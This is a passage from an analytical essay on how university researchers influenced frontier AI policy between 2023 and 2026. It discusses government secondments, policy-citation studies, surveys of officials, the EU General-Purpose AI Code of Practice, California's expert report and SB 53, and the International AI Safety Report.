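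- **Pay:** the agency and the university negotiate the split. The agency may cover all of the salary and benefits, some of them or none.

An agency can borrow a professor quickly because it doesn't have to run an ordinary federal recruitment. A loan can also be more attractive to the professor than a government job, since a professor on detail usually keeps a university salary, which may exceed federal pay scales. The university still employs the professor and, if the agency pays in full, can hire someone else to teach the courses.

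Stanford's loan of the political scientist Rob Reich to the US government shows the speed and the limits of such arrangements. On 16 April 2024, the day the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) closed, the Commerce Department named him senior adviser to the US AI Safety Institute, which it had set up after Executive Order 14110. The order's guidelines on AI safety were due 101 days later, about as long as a political science journal takes to first invite an author to revise a paper.

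Britain has made similar arrangements, though no single general statute covers them. In September 2023 the government's Frontier AI Taskforce, which became the AI Safety Institute and later the AI Security Institute, named Yarin Gal, a machine-learning researcher at Oxford, as its research director. Christopher Summerfield, an Oxford cognitive neuroscientist, later became a research director at the institute. Both kept their university posts. Oxford has therefore let its academics share their time with a government body that tests AI companies' models, although it would not let Dafoe combine his post with a job at one of those companies.

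### Access and its price

The greatest benefit of such a post may be early access to models. Outside researchers usually have to wait until a model is public to test it, but staff at a government institute may see it before release, so a professor who works there can study new models without that delay. In 2024, for example, the American and British institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before Anthropic released it.

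Companies share unreleased models on conditions that may prevent a professor on loan to government from publishing the most important findings or even mentioning them to colleagues. The loan may still improve the professor's later research by giving them a better idea of which questions officials need answered.

A shared post also creates conflicts of interest. Federal law bars officials, including professors on loan, from taking part in particular matters that would affect their own financial interests or those of their employer, such as a grant to their own university. The law does less about a professor who hopes for research money from an AI company after returning to campus, or one whose former students work there. The problem resembles GovAI's, but a university's interests are easier to reconcile with a government's than a company's are with its regulator's, because universities and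 governments are both supposed to serve the public.

Lost research time affects junior academics more than established ones. Reich was a full professor with tenure when he went to Washington, and Gal and Summerfield were also established. An assistant professor who accepted a two-year loan would spend a third of a six-year probation on it, unless the university stopped the tenure clock. David Krueger, then an assistant professor at Cambridge, did help the British taskforce plan its research before the summit, but a short advisory role disrupts a career much less than a full-time loan.

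Doctoral students also suffer when their professor is away. A machine-learning professor may supervise a laboratory of ten people whose grants and papers depend on the professor's regular attention. Part-time arrangements such as Gal's reduce the harm, but they leave the professor dividing time between two demanding jobs.

Finally, a loan ties the scholar's influence to one administration. The AI Safety Institute outlived Executive Order 14110, but in June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and changed its emphasis. Confidential advice to an office that later changes direction may leave no trace, whereas a published article stays available to the next government and to the opposition. Professors on loan do have a permanent post to return to, which most researchers at FHI never had.

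## Whose research reached AI policy, 2023 to 2026

Critics of universities conclude that academic researchers influence frontier AI policy late or not at all. Slow journals and narrow tenure rules make this plausible, but testing it requires evidence of what officials read and whom they asked for advice.

### What policy documents cite

The largest records of policy citations come from Overton, a searchable index of documents by governments, think tanks and international organisations. Its software looks for text that resembles a reference, then searches Crossref, a registry of scholarly works, for the matching DOI. Fang, Dudek and colleagues (2024), in *Science cited in policy documents*, used the index to look for policy citations of 18.3 million publications from 2010 to 2019. Policy documents had cited 3.9 percent of them by June 2020, and the share varied greatly by field.

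| Field | Share cited in a policy document (percent) |
|---|---|
| Social sciences and humanities | 12.3 |
| Life and earth sciences | 6.0 |
| Biomedical and health sciences | 5.7 |
| Mathematics and computer science | 0.9 |
| Physical sciences and engineering | 0.6 |

On these figures, a social scientist's paper is about 13 times as likely as a computer scientist's to be cited in a policy document. That is surprising if disciplinary journals keep social scientists away from policy, but the method favours social scientists. Fang and colleagues could match only publications with a DOI, which many machine-learning conference papers lack. The software may also miss preprints, because arXiv registers its DOIs with an agency other than Crossref. Only 0.4 percent of the conference papers in the sample had a policy citation, compared with 8 percent of review articles.

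Policy documents had cited 6.5 percent of the publications from 2010 but 0.8 percent of those from 2019, which had been available for much less time. If officials tend to cite work several years after it appears, an extra year in peer review matters little for research that stays valid.

Murat, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence for studying interactions between science and policy*, found scholarly references in 7.7 percent of 17.5 million policy documents in the June 2025 version of the Overton index. The share was 14.5 percent in 2020, but the index has grown more than sixfold, and many of the added documents may be of kinds that rarely carry references, so the drop doesn't show that officials have lost interest in research. Murat and colleagues also counted only references that they could find in an academic database.

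A citation in a policy document shows that someone who worked on the document knew of the research, or copied the reference from someone who did. It doesn't show that the research changed a decision, because an official can add a reference after making up their mind. The citation may not come from an official, since Overton counts think tank reports as policy documents. Research can also change a decision through a phone call or a confidential memo without being cited. Neither study separates documents on AI from the rest, so they are useful here mainly as a warning against reading much into a low count.

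### What officials say they use

The TRIP project, which surveyed international relations scholars about tenure, has also surveyed officials. In TRIP (2018), 625 people rated the importance of different sources of information for their jobs. They had all worked on national security, trade or development in the executive branch under Presidents Clinton, Bush or Obama.

| Source | Very important (percent) | Somewhat important (percent) |
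|---|---|---|
| Classified reports | 69.5 | 22.3 |
| Newspapers and magazines | 62.9 | 29.5 |
| Think tank reports | 42.4 | 52.8 |
| Policy journal articles | 35.5 | 54.1 |
| Scholarly journal articles | 18.9 | 45.9 |
| Academic books | 7.2 | 42.1 |

Officials valued the formats that earn professors the least credit towards tenure, but about 76 percent related social science research to their work at least a few times a month. Of those who described how, 68 percent said it gave them an intellectual background, and 24 percent said it applied directly to specific parts of their work. Research used as background would rarely be cited.

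In the same survey, 56 percent of respondents said lack of time to follow academic work was a very significant obstacle to colleagues using it, 45 percent said the same of its abstractness and 35 percent of its lateness. A preprint solves the lateness but leaves the official with the same 40 pages to read, whereas a good policy memo deals with all three problems.

Avey, Desch and colleagues (2022) conclude from the survey in *Does Social Science Inform Foreign Policy?* that scholarly findings can shift officials' views. In one experiment, the researchers told randomly chosen groups that 52, 74 or 93 percent of international relations experts had concluded that an unnamed policy would benefit the United States. In those groups, 27, 56 and 77 percent respectively said this would make them more likely to support it. The experiment is good evidence that officials were willing to listen, but because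 the policy was unnamed, it did not test how they would respond when lobbyists or party loyalties were involved.

About two-thirds of the respondents were 55 or older, and many were recalling jobs they had left. None answered about frontier AI, a more technical subject on which officials may need more outside help. About 47 percent thought it very important to seek out academic research when facing a novel problem, and 40 percent when they needed technical expertise. A third thought it very important when they wanted outside support for a policy, which is consistent with the suspicion that officials sometimes cite research to justify decisions they have already made.

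In a later survey, Avey, Entringer Garcia Blanes and colleagues' *TRIP Policymaker Survey 2022 Report* (2023), 89 percent of officials wanted university scholars to create knowledge for policymakers and 76 percent wanted informal advice, but only 30 percent wanted them as formal participants. The figures are rough because the response rate was 8 percent, compared with about 25 percent for TRIP's first survey of officials in 2011. The low support for formal participation makes the AI cases more striking, because several governments gave university researchers that role.

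### The EU Code of Practice

The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI describes how companies can comply with the AI Act. The European Commission's AI Office called for participants on 30 July 2024. Experts who wanted to lead the drafting had until 25 August to apply, according to Kroet's *European Commission appoints 13 experts to draft AI Code* (2024). Applying took far less time than writing a paper, but academics had to notice the call within four weeks in the middle of summer.

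The Commission announced 13 chairs and vice-chairs for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice on the day of the first plenary. Nine of them worked or studied at universities, according to the short biographies in the Commission's list, which sharing4good reproduces in *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice took place*.

| Position | Chairs and vice-chairs |
|---|---|
| Professors (4) | Yoshua Bengio (Montréal), Céline Castets-Renard (Ottawa), Alexander Peukert (Frankfurt), Matthias Samwald (Medical University of Vienna) |
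| Other university researchers and fellows (3) | Rishi Bommasani (Stanford), Marietje Schaake (Stanford), Marta Ziosi (Oxford) |
| Doctoral candidates (2) | Nitarshan Rajkumar (Cambridge), Anka Reuel (Stanford) |
| Outside universities (4) | Markus Anderljung (GovAI), Nuria Oliver (ELLIS Alicante, a research foundation), Daniel Privitera (KIRA Center, a non-profit), Alexander Zacherl (independent) |

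Two of the professors are lawyers and two work on AI. None is a political scientist, although political scientists study how states regulate dangerous technologies. The list also shows that government experience could matter as much as journal publications. Schaake had been a member of the European Parliament for ten years. Rajkumar co-founded Britain's AI Safety Institute while advising a minister, and Zacherl helped build its technical team.

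Reuel, a doctoral candidate, was a lead author of the preprint *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, so at least one of the people leading the drafting of the EU document knew the preprint's contents. She was helping to lead the drafting within three months of posting the preprint, before a journal had published it. The AI Office may have chosen her for reasons other than the preprint.

The chairs and vice-chairs led three rounds of discussion on successive drafts. Participants could comment in the meetings or in writing within two weeks. Nearly 1,000 people, including staff of AI companies, attended the first plenary. The AI Office had already received almost 430 submissions in a consultation. Three members of the European Parliament asked the Commission how it was choosing the chairs and how they could produce an adequate code so quickly. The drafters missed their April 2025 target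 by about ten weeks.

The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) credits the final version to the 13 experts, with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, later confirmed that companies could use the code to demonstrate compliance. The companies that signed have since set up a Signatory Taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to discuss how to apply the code consistently. The experts' formal role was in the drafting, so researchers who wrote the text have no guaranteed say in how it is applied.

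### California's expert report

In September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047, Governor Newsom asked three people to prepare a report on governing frontier AI. They were Fei-Fei Li, co-director of Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment. They drew heavily on their own institutions. Of the 23 contributors that Bommasani and colleagues list, 14 were at Stanford and five at Berkeley. Another, Jonathan Zittrain, had posts at Harvard and Carnegie, which makes 20 with a university affiliation. The other three worked for Carnegie. None of the 23 gave an AI company as an affiliation.

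The group published a draft on 18 March 2025 and the final report on 17 June, less than nine months after the request. The political scientist's finished paper on inspections took longer than that to get through two journals. The group still got outside criticism of its draft. The report lists 24 reviewers, of whom 20 gave a university affiliation and eight were at law schools. The public then sent in more than 60 submissions through an online form, with at least a quarter each from academia, industry and civil society.

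Bommasani and colleagues summarise the criticism and list what they changed in response. For example, they strengthened their case against relying only on computing power to decide which models a law should cover, and added material on the limits the First Amendment places on compulsory disclosure. The critics weren't anonymous reviewers with the power to reject the work, so in that respect the process was weaker than peer review. But it drew criticism from more people, in several professions, and took three months.

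The report reached legislators. In September 2025, analysts for the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote in *SB 53* (2025) that the bill "incorporates some of the Working Group's recommendations", and quoted at least six passages from the report.

| Advice in the report | SB 53 in September 2025 |
|---|---|
| Combine compulsory reporting of harmful incidents by developers with voluntary reporting by users | Developers must report critical safety incidents, and members of the public may do so |
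| Avoid general measures of company size, such as staff numbers, to decide who is covered | The strictest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million |
| Do not use computing power as the only threshold | Computing power alone defines a frontier model, and revenue then separates large developers from others |
| Make it possible to update thresholds and replace the measure | A state department recommends changes each year, but only the legislature can make them |
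| Strengthen evaluation by third parties | Developers disclose how far they used outside evaluators, but legislators dropped compulsory independent audits |

The committee's account of the risks also shows what sort of research reached its staff. It cites four arXiv preprints and one journal article, alongside newspapers, companies' safety documents and the International AI Safety Report. One of the preprints, from June 2023, describes a classroom exercise at MIT in which students used chatbots to look for ways of making a pandemic pathogen. By the hearing it was more than two years old, and much stronger models had appeared. Fast publication had brought the study to legislators, but it didn't ensure that they looked for newer research.

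SB 53 also gives universities a place in later decisions. It provides for a 14-member consortium to design CalCompute, a public computing cluster for AI research. Universities, other academic research institutions and national laboratories share four seats, labour organisations have three, public-interest groups three and technology experts four. The consortium depends on funding from the legislature, and its report is due by 1 January 2027. From 2027, the Department of Technology must also consult academics, among others, before giving its yearly advice on the law's definitions, and professors can plan for that review as they could not for a veto.

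### The International AI Safety Report

Governments commissioned the International AI Safety Report at the Bletchley summit in November 2023 to summarise the evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, its risks and ways to reduce them. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award, chairs it. An interim version came out in May 2024, shortly before the Seoul summit, and the first full report followed in January 2025. Between the two, the team grew from 75 experts to nearly 100, and about 30 countries supported the work.

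A university professor provided the scientific leadership, but a policy organisation did much of the drafting, because the lead writer of the early editions was Privitera, who runs a non-profit in Berlin. The report summarises existing research and doesn't recommend particular laws. An academic would recognise it as a review article, the kind of publication that policy documents cite most often, but no disciplinary journal could have produced it in six months.

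Because a yearly report was too slow, the International AI Safety Report team issued two shorter updates, on advances in capabilities in October 2025 and on technical safeguards in November, before publishing a second full edition in February 2026. This is the clearest example of academics changing the format of their work to suit the pace of the subject. However, the team had government backing and staff, which a professor updating a journal article does not have.

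The first full report then influenced other documents, at least in wording. Bommasani and colleagues took their definition of artificial general intelligence from it. The Assembly committee used the report's division of risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and quoted its "evidence dilemma", the problem that governments may waste effort if they act on weak evidence and act too late if they wait. A legislator reading the committee's analysis was getting the judgement of a large group of researchers eight months after the report was published.

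### Comments on the US AI Action Plan

The request for views on the Action Plan was the most open of the processes, since anyone could respond. It probably gave an individual professor the least influence, because each comment was one of more than 10,000. The total does not show how many came from universities. The responses are public, so a researcher could sort them by type of author and compare their proposals with the published plan, which would be a better test of influence than counting comments.

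Professors can also reach an agency through other people's comments. Tran and colleagues found that trade associations and civil society groups cite research in theirs. A scholar whose preprint supports a trade association's argument can reach the agency without writing to it, but the association chooses which findings to pass on.

A seat on a drafting group gives much more control over a document than submitting a comment does. The Code's chairs could revise its text, and the California group could decide what its report recommended, but people who commented on the Action Plan depended on the White House to adopt their suggestions.

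### Who took part and what it means for junior staff

The processes compare as follows.

| Process | Time from call or request to publication | University researchers in leading or writing roles | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | 345 days | 9 of 13 chairs and vice-chairs | Code for companies |
| California report | under 9 months | 20 of 23 contributors | Policy report |
| International AI Safety Report | about 6 months to the interim version, 14 to the first full report | chair; full share not counted | Review of evidence |
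| CalCompute consortium, 2026 | due by 1 January 2027 | 4 of 14 seats, shared with national laboratories | Plan for a public facility |

University researchers clearly took part, and in the two cases where participants can be counted, they outnumbered everyone else. But at least six of the 13 leaders of the EU code also worked on the international report, the California report or both. Bengio chaired the international report and reviewed the California draft. Bommasani and Reuel helped write the California report, and Anderljung reviewed it. Privitera was the international report's lead writer, and Oliver sat on its advisory panel. Officials seem to return to people whom they or their colleagues already know.

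The leaders were mostly senior. The EU list includes two doctoral candidates and a postdoctoral researcher, but nobody described as an assistant professor, the group that the argument about tenure concerns. The three junior researchers had no tenure clock running, and the professors were already established. With only nine university researchers on the list, this could easily be chance, and an assistant professor may also have less of a reputation to offer than a professor and less free time than a student. The absence does at least fit the survey finding that junior faculty at research universities do less policy work than senior faculty.

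The California report would have given an assistant professor little to show a tenure committee. It lists the 13 members of the writing group alphabetically after the two lead writers and describes their work as having "varied" from initial drafting to editing and the analysis of feedback, so a committee could not tell who had done what. Reviewers received a line in the acknowledgements. Neither contribution resembles the article in a leading journal that Pittsburgh's guidelines ask for. An established professor can take on such work without harming their career, but for a colleague three years from review it might replace an article.

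Researchers' location mattered as well as their rank. A junior researcher at Stanford worked near one of the report's leaders, while an equally good one at a university without a policy institute could only use the public form. The EU's open call was fairer in this respect because anyone could apply, and the AI Office said it considered geographical diversity and gender balance as well as expertise.

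### Other reasons for weak influence

Even where professors took part, companies and politicians often had more influence on the outcome, and tenure rules explain only some of that.

Companies know more about their models than anyone else. Critics of the California draft pointed out that outside evaluators have difficulty getting access to the systems they are supposed to evaluate, and Bommasani and colleagues proposed legal protection for such evaluators. SB 53 helps only a little. Large developers must publish summaries of their risk assessments for released models, but they send assessments of models they use internally to the state's Office of Emergency Services in confidence. Reducing professors' publication burden would not give them access to those confidential assessments.

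Stanford HAI's *Expanding Academia's Role in Public Sector AI* (2024) reports that companies had more than 1,000 times as much computing power as universities. Princeton announced the purchase of 300 advanced Nvidia chips in the same week that Meta announced 350,000. Nearly 70 percent of new AI PhDs took private-sector jobs in 2020, compared with about half in 2011. Research scientists at companies such as Meta earned about three times as much as the average computer science professor. The figures are two years old, and Stanford stands to benefit from public funding for university computing, but California's legislators accepted this account of the problem when they planned CalCompute.

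A lack of computing power explains why universities can't build or fully test frontier models, but not why they have had little influence on legal and institutional questions, which take hardly any computing power to study. Governments also sought out academic computer scientists, who evidently had something to offer without a supercomputer. If computing power were the main obstacle, one would expect governments to have passed them over and consulted lawyers and political scientists instead.

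**Lobbying.** According to the Assembly committee, legislators responded to opponents' concerns about SB 53 by removing the independent audits, cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, dropping whistleblower protection for contractors and raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups opposed the bill unless it was amended. The advocacy organisations Encode Justice, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action sponsored it.

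The academics deliberately stayed out of this bargaining. Their report takes no position on any bill, which probably helped its reputation with both sides. It also meant they had no formal role in defending the audits when trade groups asked for them to be removed. Faculty have to teach in September, while a trade association can pay people to attend every meeting. Tenure reform wouldn't change that, but universities could hire staff to follow bills for their researchers.

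In 2025, American professors worked under the same tenure system whether they sought to influence California or the federal government, but the results were very different. California's governor had vetoed one AI bill for lacking an empirical basis and needed experts to help him support another. In Washington, a new president revoked Executive Order 14110 and with it much of the policy that researchers had helped to develop. Stanford HAI describes the new administration's AI Action Plan as favouring market-driven growth and light governance. A professor who urged stricter duties on developers was unlikely to prevail there, however quickly the paper came out. This contrast is the best evidence that policymakers' willingness to use research matters more than publication speed, though it covers only two governments.

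Politicians have more freedom to choose a policy when experts disagree. In the TRIP experiment, officials were much more willing to support a policy when scholars agreed on it. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that experts disagree about how likely AI is to cause severe harm, so cautious and relaxed officials alike can find a professor who agrees with them.

### What would count as influence

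Taking part in policymaking does not prove that a scholar influenced it. Hendrix and colleagues point out in *The Cult of the Relevant* that policymaking is often opaque and that scholars may never learn whether their work affected a decision. Officials' thanks are also poor evidence of influence. When Newsom signed SB 53, the Office of the Governor of California (2025) praised the report by "world-leading AI academics and experts", and Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, thanked the governor for convening the group. Both men had reason to present the law as the work of neutral experts.

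Comparing dated drafts would give better evidence of influence. If a provision first enters a bill in the next draft after a report, in wording similar to the report's, and no company or advocacy group had already asked for it, the report is the most likely source. Interviews with the staff who made the change could confirm this. Researchers could do the same with the successive drafts of the EU code if they could also see the participants' written comments.

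SB 53 passes part of this test. Early versions dealt mainly with whistleblowers and CalCompute, and Wiener added the transparency duties in July 2025, about three weeks after the final report. That timing is hard to explain without the report. But Wiener's earlier bill, SB 1047, had already required outside audits, whistleblower protection and safety protocols published in redacted form. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes the new law as a pared-down successor to that bill. The report may therefore have mattered most by making a narrower version of SB 1047 acceptable to a governor who had rejected the original.
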